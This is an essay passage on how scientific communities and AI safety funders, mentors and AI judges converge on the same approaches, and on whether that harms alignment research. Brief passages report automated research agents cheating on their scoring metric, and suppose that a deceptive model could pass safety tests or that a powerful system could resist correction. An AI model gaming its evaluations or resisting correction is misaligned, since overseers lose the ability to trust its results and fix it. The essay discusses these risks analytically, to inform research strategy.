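If p is 0.8 and settling the dispute is worth half as much as having backed the right theory from the start, the community should divide its effort unless it is more than 70% confident in the more likely theory. If a closer deadline reduced the value of settling the dispute to a quarter of u₁, the threshold would fall to 60%. A field with less time should be willing to commit on weaker evidence, but it should still divide its effort when the evidence is close to even.

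Slowing communication is a poor choice for such a field. The ring of 100 researchers eventually reached the right answer every time, but a field that had to decide after 50 rounds would have done much better with the fully connected community. It makes more sense to publish results quickly, keep a minority of researchers on alternatives that could still work if the main approach fails, and agree in advance on what evidence would justify moving people between approaches.

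Researchers can agree on different questions at different times. Developers can often add or replace a monitor after training a model, but they have to choose between standard training and iterated amplification before they start. Continued research on alternative training methods will not help if the methods are not ready by then.

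## What past episodes in science show about too little diversity

People who model scientific communities often cite the long neglect of the idea that bacteria cause peptic ulcers. People who worry about too little diversity in research also point to continental drift, Alzheimer's disease and neural networks. In each case most researchers favored one approach, and a neglected one later did better, or critics think it would have. But a lack of diversity held the field back only if more people working on the neglected approach could have shown its value sooner with the tools available then.

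### Peptic ulcers

In the mid-twentieth century, doctors treated ulcers mainly by reducing stomach acid, with drugs or surgery. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that turned out to be the main cause of ulcers, and they later won a Nobel Prize for it.

In the usual account, an acid hypothesis and a bacterial hypothesis about the cause of peptic ulcers competed until 1954. That year the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, but he had used a stain unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. The result supposedly persuaded the whole field, and hardly anyone looked again for decades. Zollman concluded that the study had been too influential.

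In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked this account against English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Of the 162 papers they analyzed, 145 contained the letters "acid". Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those did so only in a list.

A broader search of the same medical database found 10 papers from 1943 to 1953 that mentioned both peptic ulcers and bacteria, and 13 from 1954 to 1964. That is about 0.4% of all ulcer papers in each period, so the share did not visibly drop after Palmer's study. The searches covered only one database and one language and could have missed papers, but they make it unlikely that the study ended an active line of research.

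Radomski and colleagues suggest other reasons for the neglect. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not replicate their results. A new operation that cut the nerve controlling acid secretion seemed to work well. Ulcers became much more common among soldiers during the Second World War, which drew attention to stress.

One historian counts eight factors that doctors took seriously at some point in explaining ulcers, including anatomy and an "ulcer personality". But researchers who found bacteria in the stomach usually dismissed them as accidental or as a result of the ulcer, because they believed healthy stomachs were sterile. Most of the competing theories were therefore compatible with the same mistaken assumption, and counting them would have made the field look more diverse than it was.

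Too little diversity probably delayed the discovery that bacteria cause ulcers. In 1940 Freedberg and Barron had seen spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned about the kind of stain that Palmer later used. A better stain already existed, and antibiotics were widely available by the 1950s, so a few laboratories might have connected the bacteria to ulcers decades earlier. If the bacterial hypothesis had already lost its supporters before 1954, funding a few people to keep looking might have saved it, but slower communication of Palmer's result would not have.

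### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and then moved apart. The coastlines of Africa and South America fit together, and similar fossils and rocks appear on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected the idea, partly because the forces he suggested were far too weak to move continents.

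A minority kept working on continental drift. Alexander du Toit collected evidence in South Africa, where the geological similarities with South America were easy to see. Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents in the hot rock below the crust could carry the continents. In the 1950s, measurements of magnetism in old rocks indicated that continents had moved relative to one another. Surveys of the ocean floor then revealed matching magnetic stripes on either side of underwater ridges, a sign that new sea floor forms there and spreads outward. By about 1970 most geologists accepted that continents move.

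Radomski and colleagues list continental drift among the few prominent examples of a hypothesis that scientists abandoned or ignored too soon. Neglect explains only part of the delay in accepting it. The most persuasive evidence required sensitive magnetic instruments and ocean surveys that became widely available only after the Second World War. Doubling the number of Wegener's supporters in 1930 would probably not have produced that evidence much sooner. His few supporters were still useful, because they had worked out what drift would explain and how it might happen before anyone made the decisive measurements.

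### Alzheimer's disease

According to the amyloid hypothesis, a build-up of the protein amyloid-beta in the brain sets off Alzheimer's disease. Critics argue that this idea attracted so much money and prestige that research on other possible causes, such as inflammation, infection and the protein tau, went without support for decades. Some researchers who studied those causes say they struggled to win grants and publish papers.

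Yassine (2026), in *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?*, also finds it striking how much of the drug industry converged on one strategy, but notes that it had good reasons. Mutations that cause inherited Alzheimer's pointed to amyloid, and brain scans eventually let researchers check whether a drug removed it. Yassine wonders whether the field assumed too quickly that what was true of the inherited disease was also true of the much more common form that develops late in life.

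Companies have since tested the strategy in large trials of antibodies that target amyloid. Cochrane's April 2026 review, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, combined 17 trials with 20,342 participants and found that after 18 months the drugs had a trivial effect on cognition and dementia severity. Brain swelling occurred in 119 of every 1,000 people on the drugs, compared with 12 of every 1,000 on a placebo. The reviewers recommended that research turn to other mechanisms.

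Defenders of the approach replied that the average was misleading. *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) explains that 12 of the 17 trials tested drugs that missed their main goals, and three tested a drug that its maker later withdrew. Only two trials tested drugs now in use, lecanemab and donanemab. Bart De Strooper of the UK Dementia Research Institute objected that mixing these two drugs with failures "turns therapeutic progress into statistical noise".

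The two approved drugs slow decline by 27% to 35% in people with early Alzheimer's, according to Medical Daily's *Alzheimer's Treatment Is Entering a New Era* (2026). Robert Howard, a psychiatrist at University College London, points out that the benefits in individual trials generally came to about 2% of the range of the cognitive tests. Both figures can be correct, since the 27% reduction in lecanemab's main trial was less than half a point on an 18-point scale.

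Any assessment of the decision to bet so heavily on amyloid has to include the failed drugs, because they resulted from that decision, even though a patient deciding whether to take lecanemab can ignore them. But not all of the failures count against the amyloid hypothesis. Many of the failed antibodies had little or no effect on amyloid, so their trials did not test whether removing it helps.

The order of events also supports some persistence. Several amyloid antibodies failed before lecanemab and donanemab succeeded, and if the industry had given up after the first few failures, it would have missed them. The World Alzheimer Report for 2026 treats the new drugs as part of a turning point, though *Alzheimer's Is No Longer an Untreatable Disease, Major Report Concludes. Here's Why* (Cassella, 2026) describes their effect on early decline as modest.

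The best recent evidence for the critics comes from diranersen, a drug that targets tau. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reports that after 96 weeks, people on the most effective dose had declined 38% less than those who had started on a placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the same 18-point scale. This was a mid-stage trial, and larger trials still have to confirm the result. Bell (2026), in *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer's drugs*, notes that it is unclear why higher doses did no better.

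It is plausible but unproven that the concentration on amyloid delayed a treatment for Alzheimer's. If diranersen proves effective, that will show that amyloid was not the only target worth pursuing, but not that more money for tau in 2000 would have produced a treatment by 2010. Diranersen reduces the production of tau by interfering with the genetic instructions for making it, and drugs of this kind have become practical for brain diseases only fairly recently. Several antibodies against tau failed in earlier trials.

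### Neural networks

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned from examples. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot learn some simple distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can, but researchers had no well-known way to train them, and Minsky and Papert doubted that extra layers would help much. Support moved further toward symbolic AI, in which programmers give a computer explicit rules and facts.

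A few people kept working on neural networks. In a 1974 thesis, Paul Werbos described how to train networks with several layers, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized a similar method. Neural networks went out of fashion again in the 1990s. In 2012 a large network trained on about 1.2 million labeled images won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the approach soon became standard in most of AI.

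A larger community could probably have shortened the twelve years between Werbos's thesis and the 1986 paper, because the main idea was available and few people were looking for it. The longer wait until 2012 had more to do with hardware and data. The winning network ran on graphics chips far more powerful than any computer of the 1970s, and nobody had a comparable collection of labeled images before 2009. As with continental drift, the minority contributed most by having a developed idea ready when the tools arrived.

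### Projects that paid for several approaches at once

Some projects avoided depending on one approach by funding several from the start. The Manhattan Project pursued different ways of producing fissile material, including centrifuges, which it later dropped. In 1944 it added thermal diffusion, which enriched uranium only slightly but still helped because engineers fed its product into the other plants.

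The bomb designers also benefited from a minority approach. They first planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944 they learned that plutonium made in reactors would begin its chain reaction too early for this to work. Since 1943 a small group at Los Alamos had been studying implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. The laboratory reorganized around that method, and the plutonium bomb was ready about a year later.

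Operation Warp Speed, the US program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, also spread its bets. In 2020 it backed six main candidates, two for each of three technologies: messenger RNA, harmless viruses that carry a gene into cells, and proteins made outside the body. The two RNA vaccines received US authorization that December. One of the virus-based vaccines followed in February 2021 and one of the protein vaccines in July 2022. The other two candidates never received US authorization.

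All six vaccines targeted the spike protein on the surface of the virus. If an immune response to that protein had not protected people, all six would have failed. Sharing this target was reasonable because research on related coronaviruses had already singled out the spike. The program diversified across technologies, where the greatest uncertainty was how quickly each could produce a safe and effective vaccine in large quantities.

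Parallel work was worth paying for in both cases because delay would have been far worse than duplication. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of US spending on the war. Operation Warp Speed spent more than $10 billion, compared with about $2 trillion for a single pandemic relief act. One government could fund all the approaches, and companies did not have to bear the whole cost of a failed vaccine.

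Success was also easy to recognize. Technicians could measure how much of a uranium sample was the isotope they needed. Vaccine researchers could compare infections in the vaccine and placebo groups of trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. US regulators had said in advance that they expected a vaccine to prevent at least half of cases. Managers could therefore drop weak options and expand strong ones without first settling a theoretical dispute.

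### Do centralized communities produce less reliable results?

*Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) studied diversity in ordinary research, using 51,292 published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene. It compared these claims with a large set of automated experiments, which had tested many drugs under many conditions and did not depend on what earlier papers had reported. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction.

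Overall, 55.6% of the claims replicated, compared with 50.3% expected by chance. Among claims whose effects were consistent across experimental conditions, those with little support in the literature (nearly all from a single paper) replicated 19.0% more often than expected by chance, while those with the strongest support (from about seven papers on average) replicated 45.5% more often than expected by chance.

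The main analysis covered 2,493 claims with at least two published findings. Danchev and colleagues measured how much the papers on each claim shared authors, methods and references. They also measured centralization, which is high when a few authors appear on most of the papers. When they examined each measure separately, the odds of replication were about six times as high for claims with the most independent authors as for those with the least independent authors, and the ratio was about the same for methods. The odds for the most centralized claims were 0.36 times those for the least centralized. At that ratio, a claim with a 70% chance of replicating in the least centralized community would have about a 46% chance in the most centralized one.

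Danchev and colleagues estimate that a widely supported claim studied only by a centralized group was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper. One reason may be that researchers rarely contradict themselves. Pairs of papers that shared an author agreed 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for pairs that did not.

These are correlations, and centralized communities may study different kinds of claim from decentralized ones. The measures also overlap. When the researchers put them all in one model, centralization and the amount of support accounted for most of the effect of shared methods, so we can't tell from the study how much harm shared methods do by themselves. The study also covers whether a finding is correct, not whether a field is pursuing the right idea. Its clearest implication for alignment is that five papers reporting that a safety technique works are much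 weaker evidence if the same few people wrote them all than if separate groups had written them. Danchev and colleagues acknowledge that independence has a drawback, because teams that have worked together before tend to be more productive.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

A field's leaders might also discourage new approaches. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), which studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. The two groups had followed similar trends before the deaths, so later differences are good evidence of the deaths' effects.

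After a star died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total changed little. The increase came mainly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and it was largest among papers that later became highly cited:

| Later citations, compared with other papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
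|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on different and more recent research. They did not generally overturn what the star had believed.

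The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the grant panels of the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a prominent person. The increase was larger after the deaths of more highly cited stars. It appeared smaller in close-knit subfields, though that difference was not statistically significant.

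It is less clear whether science as a whole gained. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their new work replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues also note that strong leadership may help a young field, because shared assumptions and methods let researchers build on one another's results. They draw no policy conclusions and warn that fields with expensive, specialized equipment may behave differently because insiders are likely to control access to it. Alignment research on frontier models resembles such fields, so outsiders might find it hard to enter even if the leading researchers welcomed them.

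### The episodes people remember

Famous cases of neglected ideas are a biased sample because historians write about the ones that turned out to be right. Few people remember the much larger number that scientists rejected for good reason. Suppose a field drops 200 minority hypotheses and four of them are correct. Someone who has heard only of those four will think that minority views are usually right, although 98% were wrong. Keeping two researchers on each hypothesis would occupy 400 people to save four ideas. This could be worthwhile if the ideas were valuable enough, but no one could tell that from the four famous cases.

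Doctors were right to reject one bacterial theory of ulcers. In the 1910s Edward Rosenow argued that bacteria from infected teeth, tonsils and sinuses traveled through the blood and caused ulcers, and he recommended removing the infected parts. Critics pointed out that removing every infection was dangerous and practically impossible, and that people with such infections could be healthy. By 1940 the theory had lost credibility. Rosenow was right that bacteria were involved but wrong about which ones and how. A funder at the time would have found it hard to reject his theory while continuing to support the search for bacteria in the stomach.

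Success stories are a biased sample too. People cite the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed because they worked, and seldom discuss programs that tried several approaches in parallel and failed at all of them. They also rarely call a field a monoculture if its shared assumption proves correct.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. We know about a mistaken consensus only after someone has corrected it, so any that survive are missing from the record. Radomski and colleagues argue that a whole community rarely rejects the better hypothesis, because scientists usually remain divided and a controversy follows. That is somewhat reassuring, but the argument is based on errors that scientists have already found.

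Danchev's and Azoulay's studies avoid much of this problem because they did not start from famous failures. Danchev's study used thousands of claims, both true and false, and Azoulay's used scientists' deaths regardless of whether the field later changed direction. A similar study of neglected ideas would list the minority hypotheses in several fields at a fixed date, such as 1960, then count how many turned out to be right and estimate how much sooner extra support might have established them.

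### When a correction would come too late

In all the cases of neglect, researchers could correct their course later. Patients suffered while doctors overlooked *H. pylori*, but the discovery was still useful when it came. Even then, correction took about ten years, from Warren and Marshall's first reports to 1994, when an expert panel convened by the US government recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection.

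With alignment, a late correction may not be possible. If developers relied on a flawed technique to control a system far more capable than people, the system might prevent them from replacing it. But if a less capable system misbehaves openly, developers can learn from the warning and retrain the system or shut it down. The danger is greatest if a technique appears to work until a system becomes powerful enough to resist correction.

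New instruments settled the dispute over continental drift, and faster computers helped vindicate neural networks, but neither made it dangerous to have been wrong. Some questions about aligning very capable AI may have no clear answer until someone builds such a system, which would also create the risk that the research was supposed to prevent. Alignment researchers also have no test as dependable as measuring a uranium sample, because a deceptive model can pass safety tests.

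A small minority was enough to preserve continental drift because geologists could wait half a century for better evidence. But an alternative alignment technique may have to be ready soon after the main one fails. The implosion group is a closer comparison. It had done more than a year of work when the gun design failed, and the laboratory still needed another year and a large staff to finish the bomb.

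## Why research groups converge, and proposals for spreading them out

When the main technique fails, an alternative will be ready only if researchers have already had the money, training and models to develop and test it. A few organizations supply much of the field's money, mentors and advanced models, which could push research groups toward the same agendas even if nobody intends it. AI systems that carry out research could add to this effect. But groups may also agree because the evidence favors one approach, in which case spreading them out would waste effort.

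### One very large funder

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives these rough figures, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
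| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |

Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. The effective number of funders, calculated with the Herfindahl index, rises from 1.8 to 3.0. But the OpenAI Foundation has not published the grants behind its figure, and excluding that figure lowers the effective number for 2026 to 2.4. The table also counts some money twice, when one funder gives through another, and leaves out most government spending.

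The history of the field posted on LessWrong in July 2026 gives a very different picture. It lists individual grants worth $764 million since 2005, including $177 million (only 23%) from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, $159 million from the UK AI Security Institute and $144 million from SFF. Yet a philanthropy adviser argued the same year that Coefficient Giving spends at least ten times as much as almost every other AI safety funder.

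The adviser compared what grantmakers give now, while the history totals the grants from two decades that its author could document, including government money. About £100 million of the UK institute's total paid for its founding taskforce, and that money was more like an agency's budget than a fund that outside researchers can apply to. Open Philanthropy's annual totals through 2024 come to about $304 million, so the history also omits many of its grants.

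Most of the recent growth came too late for the history to include. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, twice the total the history records for it. Current giving better indicates who decides what researchers do next, and by that measure the adviser is nearly right. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave about seven times as much as Longview and more than eleven times as much as any other funder in the table.

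A dominant funder can narrow research without telling anyone what to work on. In early 2025, many of Coefficient Giving's grantees got roughly 80% of their budgets from it. The adviser describes strategy meetings in which organizations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. Coefficient Giving had also judged most agent foundations work to be below its funding bar. That judgment may be correct, but it makes funding harder to get for one of the agendas that depend least on mainstream assumptions.

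A single funder can also disappear. The FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million when it launched in 2022, and had made about $19 million in named AI safety grants when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed that November. Some recipients had to give money back. Coefficient Giving's money comes from a different source and nobody has accused it of wrongdoing, but far more organizations would be short of money if it stopped giving.

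This concentration has an innocent explanation. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had money to give and took AI risk seriously before most other donors did, and Coefficient Giving built a staff able to spend it. Coefficient Giving tries to hedge internally, with some teams organized by subject and another that plans for advanced AI arriving within a few years. It also wants other donors to join it, and says it can typically recommend them grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety, partly because Good Ventures is not well placed to support some areas.

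The funder has too few staff to consider everything. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that the funder closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could seek out people to fill gaps they had identified. This may produce valuable work that nobody had proposed, but more of the field's new projects will also start from one organization's idea of what is missing.

### Would a second large funder help?

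The adviser would rather have two funders the size of Coefficient Giving than one twice as big. A group that one rejected could apply to the other, and people in separate organizations are more likely to disagree than colleagues in the same one. The adviser runs an advisory firm for major donors and manages a small fund, and acknowledges a conflict of interest because both could gain if donors spread their money.

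The benefit of having more than one funder depends on how independently they judge proposals. Suppose each funder has a 0.30 chance of recognizing the merit of a good but unusual proposal. With two independent funders, the proposal would have a 0.51 chance of support from at least one. If the second funder hired people with views similar to the first's, so that the correlation between the two funders' decisions was 0.5, the chance would be only about 0.40.

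Having more funders also makes it more likely that at least one will back a harmful project, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each funder independently has a 0.10 chance of wrongly approving such a project, the chance that at least one approves it is 0.19 with two funders and 0.79 with fifteen. The adviser expects fewer than fifteen large funders and recommends that they share information with each other.

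SFF has tried something similar. In 2026 it asked a panel of nine outside organizations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 grants whose possible harms were in dispute. But funders who discuss everything will start to make the same mistakes. To avoid this, they could share warnings about harm but rank proposals separately. Theoretical alignment research is unlikely to do much harm, so a funder can take chances on it more freely than on experiments with dangerous capabilities.

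The newer funders are less financially independent than they look. According to Manifund, Moskovitz is paying for $29.0 million of the $63.1 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. He also helped to fund the first round of Lightcone Commons, another new grant program. But different people choose the grants. Lightcone's evaluators include Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz and MIRI's Nate Soares, who disagree with much of the mainstream. Having different evaluators protects the field against one group's poor judgment, but the field is still vulnerable if Moskovitz loses his fortune.

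Anthropic could soon produce many more donors. Its seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would have been about $38 billion at the company's valuation in February 2026. The pledges are not legally binding, and much of the money may go to other causes. Critics also worry that these donors will share Anthropic's belief that the best way to reduce the danger is to do technical research while developing frontier models. If so, even a dozen new foundations would bring few new assumptions to grantmaking.

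### Mentors and first jobs

New researchers usually learn by working under established ones. MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with mentors, says it supports a "diverse portfolio" of agendas that might succeed in different scenarios. In an online exchange, its staff listed Nanda's interpretability research, tests for dangerous capabilities, AI systems that make predictions rather than pursue goals, mathematical theories of agents, and work on preventing conflict between AI systems.

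A critic in that exchange expected AI to take over most of this work. The critic argued that if AI companies succeed in automating science, people will mainly need to evaluate research, so MATS should train them to find flaws rather than produce new results. The critic would still keep some people on the other agendas in case automation falls short. MATS replied that the agendas can support one another and that interpretability, for example, could improve AI-assisted audits.

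Training only evaluators would commit a generation of researchers to the assumption, already made by several companies, that AI will do most of the research. But the critic is right that skill at finding flaws is useful under many assumptions. A program could teach it alongside every research agenda with little extra effort.

The number of areas on MATS's list is a poor guide to how many people train in each one. Programs have a good reason to pair beginners with experienced supervisors, since a beginner without one may waste years on ideas that others have already rejected. But an agenda with 200 researchers can supply far more mentors than one with five, so even a program that treats all agendas fairly will tend to reproduce the field's current proportions.

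The money for entering the field also comes indirectly from the largest funder. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving handed its career-transition program to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November. BlueDot chooses the recipients, but Coefficient Giving had given it $25.6 million the year before.

One remedy is to recruit people trained in other disciplines. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Mathematicians can bring methods that few alignment researchers know, although they may adopt the field's assumptions. The institute is too new to have a track record. A cheaper option is to pay the few experts in a neglected agenda to supervise students, which would directly address the shortage of mentors.

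### The models outsiders can use

Outside researchers often have to fit their work to the models they can get. A researcher with ordinary paid access to a company's model can test its behavior but usually can't inspect its internals or retrain it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow both, but most are less capable than the companies' best models. Theoretical work doesn't require inspecting or retraining a model. Researchers may therefore choose a method based on the access they have, before considering which problem matters most.

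Results from small open models may not carry over to the systems that companies sell. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's imperfect labels. The agents developed their methods on two small Qwen models. The researchers then tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, a test that an outside group could not have run. The method improved the score by only half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect they had not drawn out the model's own judgments well enough, so the method itself may be sound.

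If most outside groups study the same few open models, they all assume that those models resemble the ones that matter, but other teams can repeat their experiments exactly. Companies' frontier models also deserve special attention because they are among the most likely sources of serious danger.

More computing power would help with part of the problem. The UK institute's Alignment Project offers some of its grantees compute and expert support. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the fund, and says its money does not influence which projects are selected. Nvidia has promised compute worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. But more compute does not help researchers who need to see inside a secret model. Companies would have to let outsiders run experiments on their models in a secure setting, and commit to this for long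 enough that researchers were not afraid to publish unwelcome results.

### AI researchers with the same blind spots

Alignment researchers increasingly use language models to write code, grade answers and suggest experiments. If different models make the same mistakes, groups that never communicate could reach the same wrong conclusion.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

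Goel and colleagues found that among 130 language models, the more capable ones tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. Models used as judges also favored models similar to themselves, sometimes enough to rate a less accurate model higher. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. Similarity still predicted the grades of all nine judges after controlling for accuracy. The researchers note that their results are correlations and come from multiple-choice questions, so they may not hold for open-ended research.

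Newer studies found strong dependence among judges from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones under the variance-based formula for correlated holdings. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

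Kohli's panel got 72.0% of the answers right, hardly better than the best single judge's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when the method could use the correct answers. People disagreed on some of the questions, so a few of the models' errors may be defensible, but question difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on this test.

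The most capable models may be the least independent of one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Pairs of frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as pairs of Google's Gemini models, so mixing providers helped little.

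Adding weaker open-weight models to six frontier judges raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes judges share and how best to combine their votes. A research team could do the same before relying on several models to check a result.

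The experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that AI systems can converge in what they choose to study, as well as in how they judge answers. The researchers ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel and let them share findings. Without further guidance, the agents soon concentrated on a few kinds of method, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels. The researchers call this "entropy collapse", where entropy measures how evenly the agents were spread over 11 families of methods.

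When the researchers gave each agent a different, loosely described starting direction, the agents stayed more diverse, improved faster and ended with better results. The agents' best method closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels, compared with 23% for the best of four existing methods that two of the researchers spent a week tuning. The whole run cost about $18,000. Spreading out the work of AI researchers can therefore be very cheap and can also improve it.

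However, different starting directions do not give the agents different blind spots. The agents could check their ideas against an outside score, which many alignment questions lack, but they also learned to cheat on that score. On a related set of math problems, for example, one agent found that it could often pick the right answer by choosing the most common one. If automated researchers all exploit the same flaw in a benchmark, their agreement will look like successful replication.

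Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a follow-up in which Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for problems such as deception and flattery. Teams that adopt this approach should keep some tests hidden from the agents, preferably ones designed by another organization.

Goel and colleagues suggest that their measure could also help funders compare research bets, by checking whether different kinds of safety training change models in the same way. Their example is unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed it as an extra layer of protection alongside training a model to refuse harmful requests, but later work found that the two had similar effects. A funder who backed both as separate protections would have been less diversified than planned.

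### When agreement is good evidence

The best argument for leaving convergence alone is that informed people often agree because they are right. Suppose two approaches look equally promising beforehand, and a researcher who studies them picks the better one 70% of the time. If three researchers independently pick the same approach, there is a 93% chance that it is the better one. If two of them copied the first, the chance is still 70%.

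The 2022 forum post that described newer groups' approaches as correlated called for many more competing theories, like the incompatible interpretations of quantum mechanics. A commenter replied by quoting an interview in which Wentworth said that he, Paul Christiano and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant had started from "extremely different directions" but were all working on "basically the same problem": what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. The commenter preferred that researchers stay with agendas they find promising, even similar ones, rather than change course just to diversify.

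Wentworth's explanation was that people have to think several steps ahead before they can see the main obstacles. If so, much of the variety among newcomers exists because they haven't seen those obstacles yet, and a funder who rewards novelty may pay for ideas that experienced researchers know will fail. Work that is different for its own sake can easily be worse, as the simulated venture portfolios with many first-time founders were.

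When three researchers reach the same problem from different starting points, their agreement is better evidence than agreement among three students of one mentor. It is still weaker evidence than three independent judgments, because the researchers read and talk to one another. We also hear mostly from people who stayed in the field. If people who reached other conclusions lost their funding or left, those who remained would agree even if the evidence was mixed. Researchers who agree on a problem can still pursue different solutions, so this kind of convergence may leave a lot of room for different methods.

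The comparison with quantum mechanics also has limits. Many of its interpretations predict the same experimental results, so a physicist who chooses the wrong one usually does no harm. Alignment researchers need a method that works, and those who work on an extra theory could be improving the best ones instead. But they have little evidence about very capable systems, so early agreement among them is less convincing than it would be in a field with decisive experiments.

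A funder can test, at very little cost, how much weight to give agreement among research groups by asking several of them to rank agendas privately and give their reasons before discussing them. If the groups reach the same ranking for different reasons, the funder has good grounds to concentrate funding on the agendas they favor. If they all cite the same experiment, the funder has only one piece of evidence and should consider paying someone to repeat the experiment.

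Publishing accounts of failed research would also help. The 2022 post criticized MIRI for never explaining in detail what it had tried and why that had failed, so outsiders could not check its conclusions or avoid its mistakes. A newcomer who reads such an account may find a flaw in the original attempt or choose a more promising approach.

### Cheaper ways to spread the work

Several proposals would diversify research without needing a second funder like Coefficient Giving. One is regranting, which gives many people small budgets and lets each make grants alone. SFF has about 40 such people with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, and their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. An applicant needs to convince only one of them. The drawback, as with having many large funders, is that the most optimistic grantor decides what gets funded, but the small sums limit the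 damage.

Lotteries would go further. A panel rejects unsound proposals and then chooses at random among the rest, so the reviewers' shared tastes don't decide every close case. This might help a program like grantmaking.ai, a project hosted by Manifund. In its first round, it received 581 applications, of which reviewers endorsed 91, and gave $1 million to 33 projects. If ten of the 91 had been unusual ideas that a ranking would have put near the bottom, a lottery for 33 places would have funded between three and four of them on average.

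The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery to fund exploratory projects since 2013, and the British Academy introduced partial randomization for small grants in 2022. There is little evidence on whether the resulting research is better. A lottery can't help a proposal that reviewers wrongly screen out as unsound, so the panel that decides what enters the draw still needs people with different assumptions.

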